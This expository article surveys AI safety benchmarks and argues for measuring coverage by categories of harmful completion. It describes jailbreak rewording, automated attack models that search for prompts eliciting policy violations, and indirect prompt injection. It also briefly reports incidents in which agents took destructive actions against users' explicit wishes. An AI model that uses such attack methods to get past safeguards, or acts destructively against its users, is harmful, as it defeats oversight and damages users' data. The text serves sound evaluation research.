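# Measuring the Coverage of AI Safety Tests by Harmful Outputs Rather Than by Prompts

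## What do refusal benchmarks test, and what would it mean to start from harmful completions?

Developers test whether language models will help with things they should not. Most of these tests start from requests. A tester collects hundreds or thousands of harmful requests, sends them to the model and counts the answers that break the rules. A less common kind of test starts from the answers. The tester lists the kinds of harmful text that the model must never produce, then searches for any input that makes the model produce each kind. A model can pass a test with a long list of requests and still give some kind of harmful answer to a request worded the right way.

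A *large language model* is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write, translate or summarise text. A *prompt* is the input someone gives the model, and a *completion* is the model's output. For an agent (a model that operates software), a completion may be an action instead of text. Developers train their models to respond to some prompts with a *refusal*, a statement that the model will not help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses *jailbreak* to mean an attempt to get past such safeguards with a specially designed prompt. A *judge* decides whether a completion is harmful. The judge may be a person, a small classifier that has learned from labelled examples, or a second language model with a written rubric.

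### From a list of prompts to a score

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses the term *refusal benchmark* for a set of harmful questions to which refusing is the only safe reply. MedSafetyBench, for instance, consists of harmful medical requests.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of this type, built by the industry consortium MLCommons. The team ran some 12,000 prompts on twelve models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. From these, they took the 75 prompts in each harm category that the most models handled safely, and two reviewers chose 24 of the 75, preferring short, direct requests that are easy to reword. The eleven categories, which range from violent crime to privacy, gave 264 *seed prompts*. Eight models answered each seed prompt in its original form and again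 after the team reworked it with known jailbreak techniques. A panel of language models, calibrated against human labels, judged the answers.

Write x for an input, M for the *target model* (the model under test) and y for a completion, so that y = M(x). Because a model normally picks its words partly at random, the same x can give a different y on another day. A policy forbids certain classes of completion, the *harm categories* C1 to Ck. The judge is a function J, with J(y) = 1 if it places y in one of those categories and J(y) = 0 if it does not. For n prompts with one completion each, the *attack success rate* is

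attack success rate = [J(y1) + J(y2) + … + J(yn)] / n

Testers often use this name even when nobody has disguised the prompts. Some count listed behaviours instead of attempts, so a behaviour counts as a success if any one of many attempts succeeds. According to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), testers usually generate one completion per prompt, often with the randomness set to zero. Completions that are neither harmful nor safe refusals complicate any such count, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports their rate separately from the rates of the other two.

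The score depends on J, and testers do not agree on it. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates, partly because the field has no standard definition of success. Some studies count a jailbreak as successful if the model does not explicitly refuse, others if it makes a real attempt to answer, and others only if the answer serves the harmful purpose. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of safe response, and refusal is only one of them, so a judge that checks only for refusals will label some harmless answers harmful.

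In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split five benchmarks into prompts and scorers (the judge plus its rubric and threshold). They ran all 25 combinations on 13 open models, giving every scorer the same stored completions. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of completions unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer marked about 45% of the same completions unsafe, and JailbreakBench's about 12%. Across all the combinations, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

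### Two questions about the same model

A benchmark score is at best an estimate of

Pr[J(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D

where D is a *prompt distribution*, the probabilities with which different prompts turn up. The estimate is only as good as the claim that the test prompts are draws from a D that someone can name. The MLCommons seeds are plainly not a sample of what users type, since the team filtered them for difficulty and then for convenience. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% report a pass-or-fail share as their main or only result. Benchmark papers sometimes present such shares as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues would rather see them called sample proportions or observed frequencies, and that seems right: a share of a collected list is not the chance of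 harm in use.

Output-based testing replaces the average with a question about existence. For each category Ci:

Is there an allowed input x for which Pr[M(x) is in Ci] ≥ p?

If there is, Ci is *reachable* with probability p, and an input together with the harmful completion it produced is a *witness*. Searching for a witness is called *elicitation*. The threshold p is needed because a model that picks its words at random gives almost any text some tiny probability.

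Testers also need to define which prompts are allowed. In *ASTRA*, Xu, Shen and colleagues describe an AI coding assistant as a map from all possible prompts to all possible responses, only some of which are safe. A tester looks for prompts that produce unsafe responses. Xu and colleagues search only among realistic requests that fit the assistant's job. This is defensible for a coding product, but someone who asks the assistant for a short story may still reach a category of harmful response that the search missed.

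A firm "no" to the existence question would be more useful than a low rate. Suppose no allowed input produces a completion in any given category with probability p or more. Then the chance of a completion in at least one of the k categories is below k × p for every input, and therefore for any distribution of user requests. With 50 categories and p at one in a million, that chance is below one in 20,000. A low rate under one prompt distribution does not guarantee a low rate under another. A "yes" is weak evidence of how often such completions occur, because the input that produces one may be a prompt that no user will ever type.

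### A model that passes 1,000 prompts

A hypothetical model has ten categories of harmful completions. One category, C7, consists of completions that disclose a private person's home address. The model refuses every request for such an address in English but grants every one in Portuguese. In real use, one request in 5,000 is a Portuguese request for such an address, and the model answers everything else safely.

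A tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from real use. The chance that the sample contains no Portuguese request for an address is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or about 82%, so the most likely result is a perfect score. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which is true, since the actual rate is 0.02%. But C7 is still reachable, and a service with a million requests a day would give out about 200 addresses daily.

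If the tester instead uses a ready-made English dataset, the chance of missing the failure is 100%, even with a million prompts. Someone who started from C7 would at least have a definite target and a reason to vary the language. They might not think of Portuguese, but if they did, one disclosed address would show that the failure exists, however many times the model refused in English.

The MLCommons results are a real but less clear-cut counterpart. Over all eight models, Maple and colleagues found unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain seeds and 18.65% of the reworded ones, although the harmful purpose behind each pair of prompts was the same. In some categories, including child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons, models rarely failed on plain prompts but failed more often after rewording. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because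 they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The judging panel also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, which makes both percentages less reliable. Despite these doubts, the results show that a score depends on how the prompts are worded as well as on their harmful purposes.

### What the existing prompts contain

How much a sample misses depends on where its prompts come from. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviews 144 open safety datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. The Portuguese example is plausible, since 113 of the datasets (78.5%) are in English only and another ten are in Chinese only. About half of the datasets are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Language models wrote all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023, and 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 reuse older ones in whole or in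 part. Very few contain prompts that real users typed. A dataset's size is also a poor guide to its breadth. For example, HolisticBias, a test of social bias, has 459,800 test cases, all built from 26 sentence templates.

Repetition shrinks the lists further. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pools 1,033 prompts from three widely used benchmarks, HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and drops 183 as near-duplicates. The researchers found this gap by comparing the pool with MLCommons' list of harm categories: it had no prompts on privacy or on suicide and self-harm, so they wrote 30 by hand. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, 38 of the 200 test questions are near-repeats, so the set counts as 162 independent questions. An error margin calculated as if all 200 were independent should be about 11% wider.

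Developers also choose among the datasets inconsistently. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries of a public leaderboard in July 2024. Thirteen reported no safety evaluation, and eleven of the other sixteen used undisclosed data of their own. Together, the releases used only 14 open datasets, six of them only once. The most used was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods.

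Some companies now report their results in much more detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives separate results for harmful requests, harmless requests on sensitive subjects, longer conversations and agents. It also reports that the new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. This comparison shows a trend on one company's test set, but it does not show which harmful completions prompts can still elicit.

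In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gaps between datasets directly. They turned the prompts of five benchmarks into vectors with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning near one another, then reduced the vectors to two dimensions and clustered them. This produced six clusters, with labels such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. The benchmarks cover these clusters unevenly, with GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. Median prompt length is between 55 and 136 characters in three of the benchmarks and above 700 in the other two, so some of the distance between datasets may reflect format rather than subject.

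The count of six clusters deserves little weight. The clusters score 0.47 on a measure of separation that runs up to 1, one of the two methods for choosing the number of clusters gave five, and the team settled on six partly because they expected more. They also accepted an 85% confidence level where 95% is customary. The finding of uneven emphasis is more reliable, but the method has a limit that better statistics would not remove, because it maps only existing prompts. The map can show that one benchmark has few prompts where another has many, but it cannot show a gap where all five leave out a kind of harm. Distance between prompts also does not measure distance between completions. Two very different requests can lead to the same harmful text, and changing one word can make the difference between a refusal and an answer.

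### What a guarantee from completions would need

A tester who starts from harmful completions doesn't have to rely on having sampled the right prompts. But a guarantee would require a complete list of harmful completions, a reliable judge, and a search whose failure shows that no prompt elicits them.

The list matters because a result for C1 to Ck covers only those categories. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks in their review test only predefined, known risks, and that only 34% specify which risks they leave out. HarmBench, which organises its tests around a list of harmful behaviours, was one of the three sources in the pool that did not cover privacy or self-harm. Naming a category is not enough either. The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared all take their categories from the usage policies of large AI companies. They rank models in much the same order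 on fraud (a mean rank correlation of 0.84) but in quite different orders on privacy (0.29), so "privacy" probably does not refer to the same class of completions in each.

The judge J decides which completions count as witnesses. If it flags harmless completions, the tester will report categories as reachable when the model has produced nothing harmful, and if it misses harmful ones, the tester will overlook real witnesses. Ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness, as does output-centric training, in which developers reward a model for safe content rather than for refusing. Searching makes the problem worse because a method that tries thousands of inputs until J(y) = 1 will also find inputs whose completions J wrongly flags as harmful.

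Anyone can check a witness by running the input again, but an empty search result is only as informative as the search method. If the tester in the example tries English and French, finds no address and stops, "nothing found for C7" is accurate, but it is evidence of safety only if someone can say how likely the method was to try Portuguese.

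## How can coverage of harmful completions be measured?

A tester who has searched for a witness in every category on a list still has to turn the results into a number. The simplest is the share of categories with at least one witness, but other measures can give very different figures for the same results. Most of them fit one formula, in which wi is the weight of category Ci, and ci is 1 if the results for Ci meet some standard and 0 if they do not:

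coverage = (w1·c1 + w2·c2 + … + wk·ck) / (w1 + w2 + … + wk)

The standard for counting a category as covered can be one harmful completion or a thousand. Categories can be weighted equally, or their weights can depend on how many subcategories they have, how serious their harms are or how often users ask for them.

### One witness per category

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by counting how many of six threat categories an automated attack triggers. (*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its failures.) The categories have equal weight, and each counts as covered after a single success, which is the lowest standard. This score suits the question of whether a model can produce a given type of harmful output at all, because one example is enough to show that it can.

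A score based on the share of risk categories covered soon stops rising. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated attack on AI agents, reached all nine of its risk categories and used all twelve of its attack strategies within the first 500 successes. After that, coverage by category stayed at 100% and gave the testers no further information, although the search was still finding new pairings of category and strategy. Of the 108 possible pairings, it had found just over 95 for one type of attack and just over 65 for another.

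A single success may also be a mistake by the judge, and longer searches produce more of these mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless completions, a search that generates 10,000 of them will yield about ten false successes. Requiring many successes protects against this, but the test then no longer measures whether the search can succeed even once.

### More than a thousand successes: Jailbreak-Zero

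*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, sets a much higher standard. It criticises what it calls *example-based* evaluation, in which testers try to elicit each behaviour on a fixed list. No list covers every risk, and someone has to extend it whenever a policy changes. Developers can also train a model to refuse the listed examples, so a better score may reflect memorisation.

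In *policy-based* evaluation, the tester starts from written definitions of whole classes of harmful response. Any prompt counts as a success if the judge finds that the response violates the policy in question. Hu and colleagues use the 14 categories of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Their coverage formula is

coverage = (1 / PL) × Σp Σl 1[x(p,l) > N]

where P is the number of policies, L the number of languages and x(p,l) the number of unique successful prompts that the search finds for policy p in language l. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With 14 policies and 8 languages, the score is an average over 112 pairs, all with the same weight.

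The count x(p,l) is meaningful only with a fixed budget, because a search that finds new successes at any steady rate will pass any N if it runs long enough. Hu and colleagues allow 10,000 prompts per pair from an *attack model* (a language model that writes the prompts) and set N at 1,000, so a pair is covered if more than a tenth of the prompts are unique successes. To prevent small edits from inflating the count, they accept a new prompt only if its bigram similarity (overlap in pairs of adjacent words) with every earlier success is below one third. They chose that cut-off by inspecting prompts by hand.

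The experiments used only English, a narrower scope than the formula's, so the score moved in steps of one fourteenth. For each policy, the attack model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote 20,000 prompts. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt five times. A prompt counted only if the judge found all five answers unsafe, which is stricter than the formula requires.

Hu and colleagues report two further metrics because a search can score well on coverage by repeating one trick. *Diversity* is the average number of distinct topics in a sample of up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy, estimated by clustering the prompts by meaning. *Fidelity* measures how closely the prompts resemble what real users type. The team trained a small language model on real user prompts, then divided its perplexity on those prompts by its perplexity on the generated ones. Perplexity is high when the model predicts a text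 poorly, so a higher ratio means the attacks look more like ordinary requests.

| Attack model | Policies covered | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 (64%) | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid the topic of an earlier success | 8 of 14 (57%) | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successful and failed prompts | 13 of 14 (93%) | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
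| Trained on a more varied set | 12 of 14 (86%) | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on a varied set and for realism | 12 of 14 (86%) | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The attack model with the best coverage has the worst diversity and the worst fidelity. Pushing for variety or realism reduces coverage by about one policy. The model in the last row still beats the untrained attack model on all four measures, so a better search can avoid some of the trade-off. Coverage is also rather insensitive to changes in the average success rate. One setting that steered the untrained model towards realistic prompts cut its average success rate from 21.1% to 12.6% but reduced coverage by only one policy.

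As Hu and colleagues point out, high coverage can mean a more effective search or a less safe model. All the rows above concern the same target, so the rise from 9 policies to 13 comes entirely from the search. When the team instead kept the untrained attack model and changed the target, it covered 9 policies on Llama 3.1 models and 11 on Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, a difference that comes from the targets. Comparing results is misleading when both the attack model and the target have changed. The untrained attack model succeeded 21.1% of the time against the original target. After the target had two rounds of extra safety training, the trained attack model, which the team retrained each round, still succeeded 39.4% of the time. Someone who saw only these two figures would conclude that the safety training had made the target less safe.

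The high threshold has another drawback. If the search found 900 unique prompts for a policy and each produced five unsafe answers out of five, the policy would count as uncovered, even though the model could clearly be made to violate it. The metric measures how easily an attack model finds failures. The policies define harm by the response, but Hu and colleagues count only inputs within each policy. Their x(p,l) counts different prompts, and their diversity metric clusters prompts too. A thousand differently worded requests that all lead to the same harmful text would therefore pass the threshold.

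### Splitting a category

A search over 14 categories might find at least one success in nine of them and more than 1,000 in three. Coverage would be 9/14, or 64%, if one success is enough to count a category as covered, and 3/14, or 21%, if more than 1,000 are required. Both figures are correct, so a company could cite either in a press release.

Dividing one category in two, for instance by separating financial fraud from identity theft, does not change the model or the search results.

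| Change to the list | At least one success | More than 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/14 = 64% | 3/14 = 21% |
| Split a category with no successes | 9/15 = 60% | 3/15 = 20% |
| Split one with 1,500 successes into 800 and 700 | 10/15 = 67% | 2/15 = 13% |
| Split one with 3,000 successes into 1,500 and 1,500 | 10/15 = 67% | 4/15 = 27% |

In the third row, the same edit raises one score and lowers the other. If the tester then reruns the search with a full budget for each half, that kind of harm gets twice as many attempts, and the scores may change again. Two coverage figures are comparable only if they use the same list, threshold and budget per category.

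Finer categories can still reveal differences that an average over a broader category would hide. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) reports results for 314 narrow categories grouped under broader headings. Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of request under "political persuasion" but often complied with requests for political advertisements.

### Counting cells or counting leaves

*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, an audit of published attacks and benchmarks by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), shows most clearly how much category size can matter. The team started with 932 papers on attacks against language models, from 2023 to the first half of 2026. A language model extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks that work on a finished model, and the team merged these into 2,521 distinct groups. It then sorted the groups into a taxonomy of 507 *leaves*, or lowest-level types. The papers supplied examples for 401 leaves,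 and the team added the other 106 from the wider security literature and its own reasoning about threats.

They then placed every leaf in a matrix. The four rows are the attacker's goals, and the six columns are the layers of defence that attacks bypass. The table shows the number of leaves in each cell, and bold marks cells that at least one of three main benchmarks tests.

| Attacker's target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
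|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked system or tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Leaked information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench covers four cells in the top row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, cover the same two cells under indirect injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Together, the three benchmarks cover 6 of 24 cells (25%), or 4 (17%) without the two partly covered cells. Iyer and colleagues also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which added no new cells.

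But the six covered cells contain 78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 of the 507 leaves, or 81%. The benchmarks test the cells that researchers have written most about, and those cells have the most leaves. The 81% also overstates coverage because it includes every leaf in a covered cell, whether or not a benchmark tests it. For example, HarmBench's 18 attack methods are counted as covering 364 leaves.

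Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure. They argue that the number of leaves reflects research attention, and that attacks that disrupt a service have few leaves because few people have studied them. This is a good argument against counting leaves. Leaves are also not a natural unit, since 60 of them each contain ten or more distinct techniques and one contains 126. The taxonomy also has no leaf for leaking information through indirect injection, although two of the three benchmarks test for it.

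Weighting all cells equally is also a choice. Hijacking an agent by manipulating its internal activations requires access that few attackers have, yet its cell counts as much as the one for persuading a model to write something harmful. Iyer and colleagues also incorrectly claim that splitting rows or columns can only lower the percentage. If they split the top row into violent and non-violent harms, for example, and HarmBench tested the same four techniques on both, coverage would rise to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%. They are right that no regrouping of the other rows and columns would fill the empty row for disrupted service or the empty column for model internals.

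The larger problem for output-based testing is that the cells classify attacks as well as outcomes. The same harmful text falls in one cell if a persuasive prompt produced it and in another if a coded prompt did. Only the rows describe outcomes, and the three benchmarks cover three of the four rows, so outcome coverage is 75%. Even that figure is a weak measure, because the top row groups hate speech, fraud advice and weapons instructions together, and a benchmark could omit most of what a company's policy prohibits and still fill that row.

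### Weighting by traffic and by severity

Real use offers weights that do not depend on how someone drew up the list. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the share of real conversations that fall in it:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The refusal rates are all fairly high, from 81% for violence and extremism to 98% for self-harm. The products are much further apart: about 1 in 90,000 conversations for self-harm, 1 in 15,000 for hate, 1 in 650 for violence and 1 in 110 for sexual content. (The published table has 1 in 87 for violence and about 1 in 830 for sexual content, which is what results if the two prevalences change places.)

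Prevalence can also serve as the weight wi in a coverage score. Sexual content accounts for 86% of the conversations in these four categories, so a search that reached only sexual content would have 86% coverage when weighted by prevalence, compared with 25% under equal weights. A search that reached only the other three categories would have 14% coverage when weighted by prevalence and 75% under equal weights.

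Weighting harmful completions by how often they occur in real traffic gives rare disasters almost no influence on the measure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate misbehaviour rates by having a new OpenAI model answer prompts from real conversations with an older one. They warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%.

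Severity weights could restore the balance, but few benchmarks have any. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, has an explicit formula:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. E and N, each from 1 to 4, rate how usable the answer is and how much risk it adds. The lowest-rated answer to a level-5 question scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25, more than the 1.0 for the highest-rated answer to a level-1 question. That ordering may be right, but it comes from the choice to multiply. Because H rates the question, the same text can get different scores depending on what the user asked.

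A yes-or-no count of successful attacks can miss serious events. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents on a scale starting at level 0. A filter on the agent's tools reduced the ordinary attack success rate to zero, but the agent still reached level 4 through another channel in one episode (2% of the total).

### What was tried and what was found

All the measures so far can obscure the difference between search coverage, the share of categories the tester searched, and failure coverage, the share in which the tester found harmful completions. Suppose that in the list of 14 categories, the tester spent the full budget on twelve, found harmful completions in nine of them, and did not search the other two. Search coverage is 12/14, or 86%, and failure coverage is 9/14, or 64%. The 64% does not distinguish the three categories searched without success from the two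 never searched. A developer hopes for high search coverage and low failure coverage, so it is unfortunate that people call both "coverage".

Some published metrics measure only search coverage. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) generates test prompts from written policies and reports the share of rules for which it produced at least one violating request, regardless of how the model answers. For agents, *X-AgentRed* (2026) divides the number of different tools the agent used during the tests by the number available, and has two separate judges assess harm. Jailbreak-Zero instead gives every policy the same budget, so search coverage is complete by design and the reported score measures only failures.

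In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divide prompts into a grid of 625 cells, according to how indirect a request is and how much authority the user claims. They then search for the most harmful response in each cell, using 15,000 queries per model. On GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72% of the cells and found no failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, it filled only 227 cells (36%), but 146 of them contained failures. Another search method filled 395 cells on GPT-OSS-20B but found failures in only 73, half as many as the first search.

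GPT-5-Mini's result of no failures depends on the cut-off. A cell counts as a failure if its harm score is above 0.5, and this model's scores averaged 0.47 and peaked at exactly 0.50, so a slightly lower cut-off would have counted many cells as failures. The grid also describes prompts, although Munshi and colleagues call the share of cells filled "behavioral coverage". A full grid would show that the search had tried every combination of indirectness and claimed authority, but the search could still have missed whole categories of harm. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses a similar search on a grid of 25 cells, notes that its grid does not cover the space of possible texts, so its coverage figure applies only to the kinds of attack on its axes.

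*T-MAP* (2026) avoids part of the problem by recording how far an attack got in each cell, which separates partial successes from completed ones. But this doesn't show how much effort went into each cell. X-AgentRed's documentation warns that two methods with the same number of recorded test paths may have had quite different budgets, because one of them repeats its searches.

The wording of the attackers' instructions also affects how many attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attack model and search method fixed and varied only the instructions across 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely led to more successes than those in between. Explicit definitions of harm were associated with fewer successes, which is a problem for a method that begins by defining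 harms. Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and they want testers to publish their instructions with their results. A search record that included the instructions would show, for each category, what the attackers were looking for, how many attempts they made and what they found.

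## How complete can a list of harmful completions be?

A search record has entries only for the categories on the tester's list, so if the list omits a kind of harm, the record will not show that it is missing. Several organisations have published lists that a tester could use, but only some of these lists classify completions.

### Requests, completions and actions

The list closest to what output-based testing needs comes from MLCommons. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes its safety benchmark, defines twelve hazards. Five can cause physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five others are unlikely to cause physical harm: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. Sexual content and specialised advice are harmful only in some settings, so an operator can leave them out. Each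 definition distinguishes acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Under privacy, for example, a response may contain public information about a person but not a non-public home address, a password or a bank account number.

A prompt meant to test one hazard may draw a response that violates another. MLCommons tells its annotators to mark such a response as unacceptable but doesn't require them to identify its hazard category. These labels are enough to calculate an overall grade, but calculating a coverage score also requires the category.

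The current version of the standard, 1.4, keeps the twelve hazards. Maple and colleagues explain that the definitions are in one document and the rules for what counts as a violation are in another, so MLCommons can change a threshold without changing the list. They also distinguish hazards, which are harmful outcomes, from attacks, which are ways of causing them.

Llama Guard uses a closely related list. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4 gives 14 categories, each defined by content that AI models should not create, although the classifier also applies them to users' prompts. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card, 13 hazards come from an MLCommons list, and Meta added code interpreter abuse for models that can run code. The thirteenth hazard is elections, which *AILuminate* places under specialised advice.

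*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is much more specific, listing 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text and 110 involving images. The behaviours fall into seven subject categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each behaviour, an attack method generates inputs until a classifier detects the behaviour in the model's completion. This is close to output-based testing, except that the behaviours are phrased as tasks for the model, so they describe a request as much as a result.

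*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) classifies requests into 44 topics, with ten instructions each, and its judge checks whether the response fulfils the instruction. *AIR-Bench 2024* also tests through requests, with 5,694 across 314 categories. Each category has its own judging prompt, but a response gets full marks only for refusing.

The same harmful action by an agent can have several causes. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sort 40 benchmarks under ten risks, which include direct misuse, indirect prompt injection, tool misuse, and memory and state. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file. This is misuse if the user asked for it, injection if a web page contained the instruction, and tool misuse if the agent mistyped the file's name. Li and colleagues classify such cases by root cause, which helps developers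 fix them, but a list of harmful actions needs only one entry for all three. BAD-ACTS, one of the 40 benchmarks, starts from actions and has 188 examples in 17 categories, which would give a backward search definite targets.

| List | What it classifies | Size | Where the categories come from | Do the definitions apply to outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons hazards, version 1.4 | Responses | 12 hazards | A working group with outside specialists | Yes |
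| Llama Guard 4 | Prompts or responses | 14 categories | MLCommons, plus code interpreter abuse | Yes |
| HarmBench | Behaviours, phrased as tasks | 510 behaviours in 7 categories | Four companies' policies and the researchers' judgement | Yes, though each behaviour doubles as a request |
| SORRY-Bench | Requests | 44 topics | Ten earlier datasets | No |
| *AIR-Bench 2024* | Risks, tested through requests | 314 categories in 45 groups | 8 government frameworks and 16 company policies | Partly |
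| Agent risks in Li and colleagues | Causes and effects of agents' failures | 10 risks | Research literature | Partly |

### Policies, incidents and clusters

Most of these lists start from written rules. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write behaviours that "most reasonable people would not want" a public model to exhibit. A list made this way inherits the omissions of its sources. *AIR-Bench 2024* draws on government rules from the European Union, the United States and China as well as company policies, and checks three other benchmarks against its 45 mid-level groups. HarmBench covered 12 groups, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. At least eight were missing from all three, including automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity and deterring people from voting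 or other democratic participation.

Each of the three benchmarks drew on company policies, including OpenAI's and Meta's, so their overlapping gaps are not surprising. The comparison is somewhat unfair because *AIR-Bench 2024* was built to cover all 45 groups. Its list also depends on what lawmakers and companies had thought to prohibit by 2024.

Incidents can reveal failures that no policy mentions. When an agent's working memory fills up, its software may summarise the older text to make room, and the summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' explicit wishes. None of the 40 benchmarks tests for this. But these incidents reveal a new cause of harm rather than a new harmful action. A list of harmful actions would already include destroying a user's data without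 permission, and the tester's mistake would be to search for it only in short conversations. Incidents are also a poor guide to harms that have not happened yet or that nobody reported. For the worst harms, it would be reckless to wait for a first example.

The third method is to cluster a large number of completions by meaning and have people name the clusters that look harmful. This could reveal categories that nobody had thought of. None of the lists in the table was made this way, although some projects have used parts of the method. For example, MLCommons clustered its benchmark's prompts into 13 groups and had GPT-4 label them, but it did this to check the prompts and already had a hazard list.

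Clustering can find only what models have already produced. If a model refuses every request testers try for some kind of harmful content, there are no harmful completions of that kind to cluster. This is circular, because testers need the list to guide their search for harmful completions but can build it only from completions they have already found. Clustering can also miss rare completions, because a handful of odd texts among a million will probably end up in a larger neighbouring group.

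Choosing topics by how models behave can distort a list in another way. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 18,000 questions with their responses and kept those that models refuse when nobody uses a jailbreak. Its core set has 15 topics that all the tested models refuse. This makes sense for measuring jailbreaks, since a question that the model answers anyway doesn't test one. But as a list of harms, the core set would leave out whatever models do readily. Five topics, including legal advice, political uses and word-for-word copying of protected text, are in a separate set because vendors' policies or models treat them differently.

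### Broad categories and narrow ones

A category such as "hate speech" covers many kinds of completion, and models refuse some more often than others. In the *AIR-Bench 2024* results, the models mostly refused to write hate speech about people's age, but many rarely refused when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information. In the self-harm category, they generally refused less often when requests were about cutting than when they were about suicide or eating disorders.

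Broad categories mainly cause problems when a search fails, since a successful search needs only one example from the category. A tester who tried only hate speech about age, and failed to elicit it, might conclude that the model could not be made to produce any hate speech. Li and colleagues found the same problem in counts of benchmarks. Risks from several agents working together have nine dedicated benchmarks, more than any other risk on their list, but none tests failures that cascade from one agent to the next in production systems.

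The obvious remedy is to divide broad categories into narrower ones. Xie and colleagues split "illegal activities", a category in several older datasets, into topics such as fraud and animal-related crimes. Other datasets have categories as narrow as tax fraud, which a tester could split again by country, type of tax and method. This splitting has no natural stopping point, and each split increases the number of prompts needed. Hu and colleagues allowed 10,000 prompts per category and language for Jailbreak-Zero. At that rate, a search over 14 categories in one language takes 140,000 prompts. A search over the 314 categories of *AIR-Bench 2024* takes 3.14 million in one language and about 25 million in eight.

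A finer list also makes a clean result weaker, because the limit on the total chance of a harmful completion, k × p, grows with the number of categories. With p at one in a million, the limit is about one in 71,000 for 14 categories and one in 3,200 for 314, even if both lists cover exactly the same harms. To give the same overall assurance with the longer list, the tester would have to show that completions in each category are about 22 times rarer.

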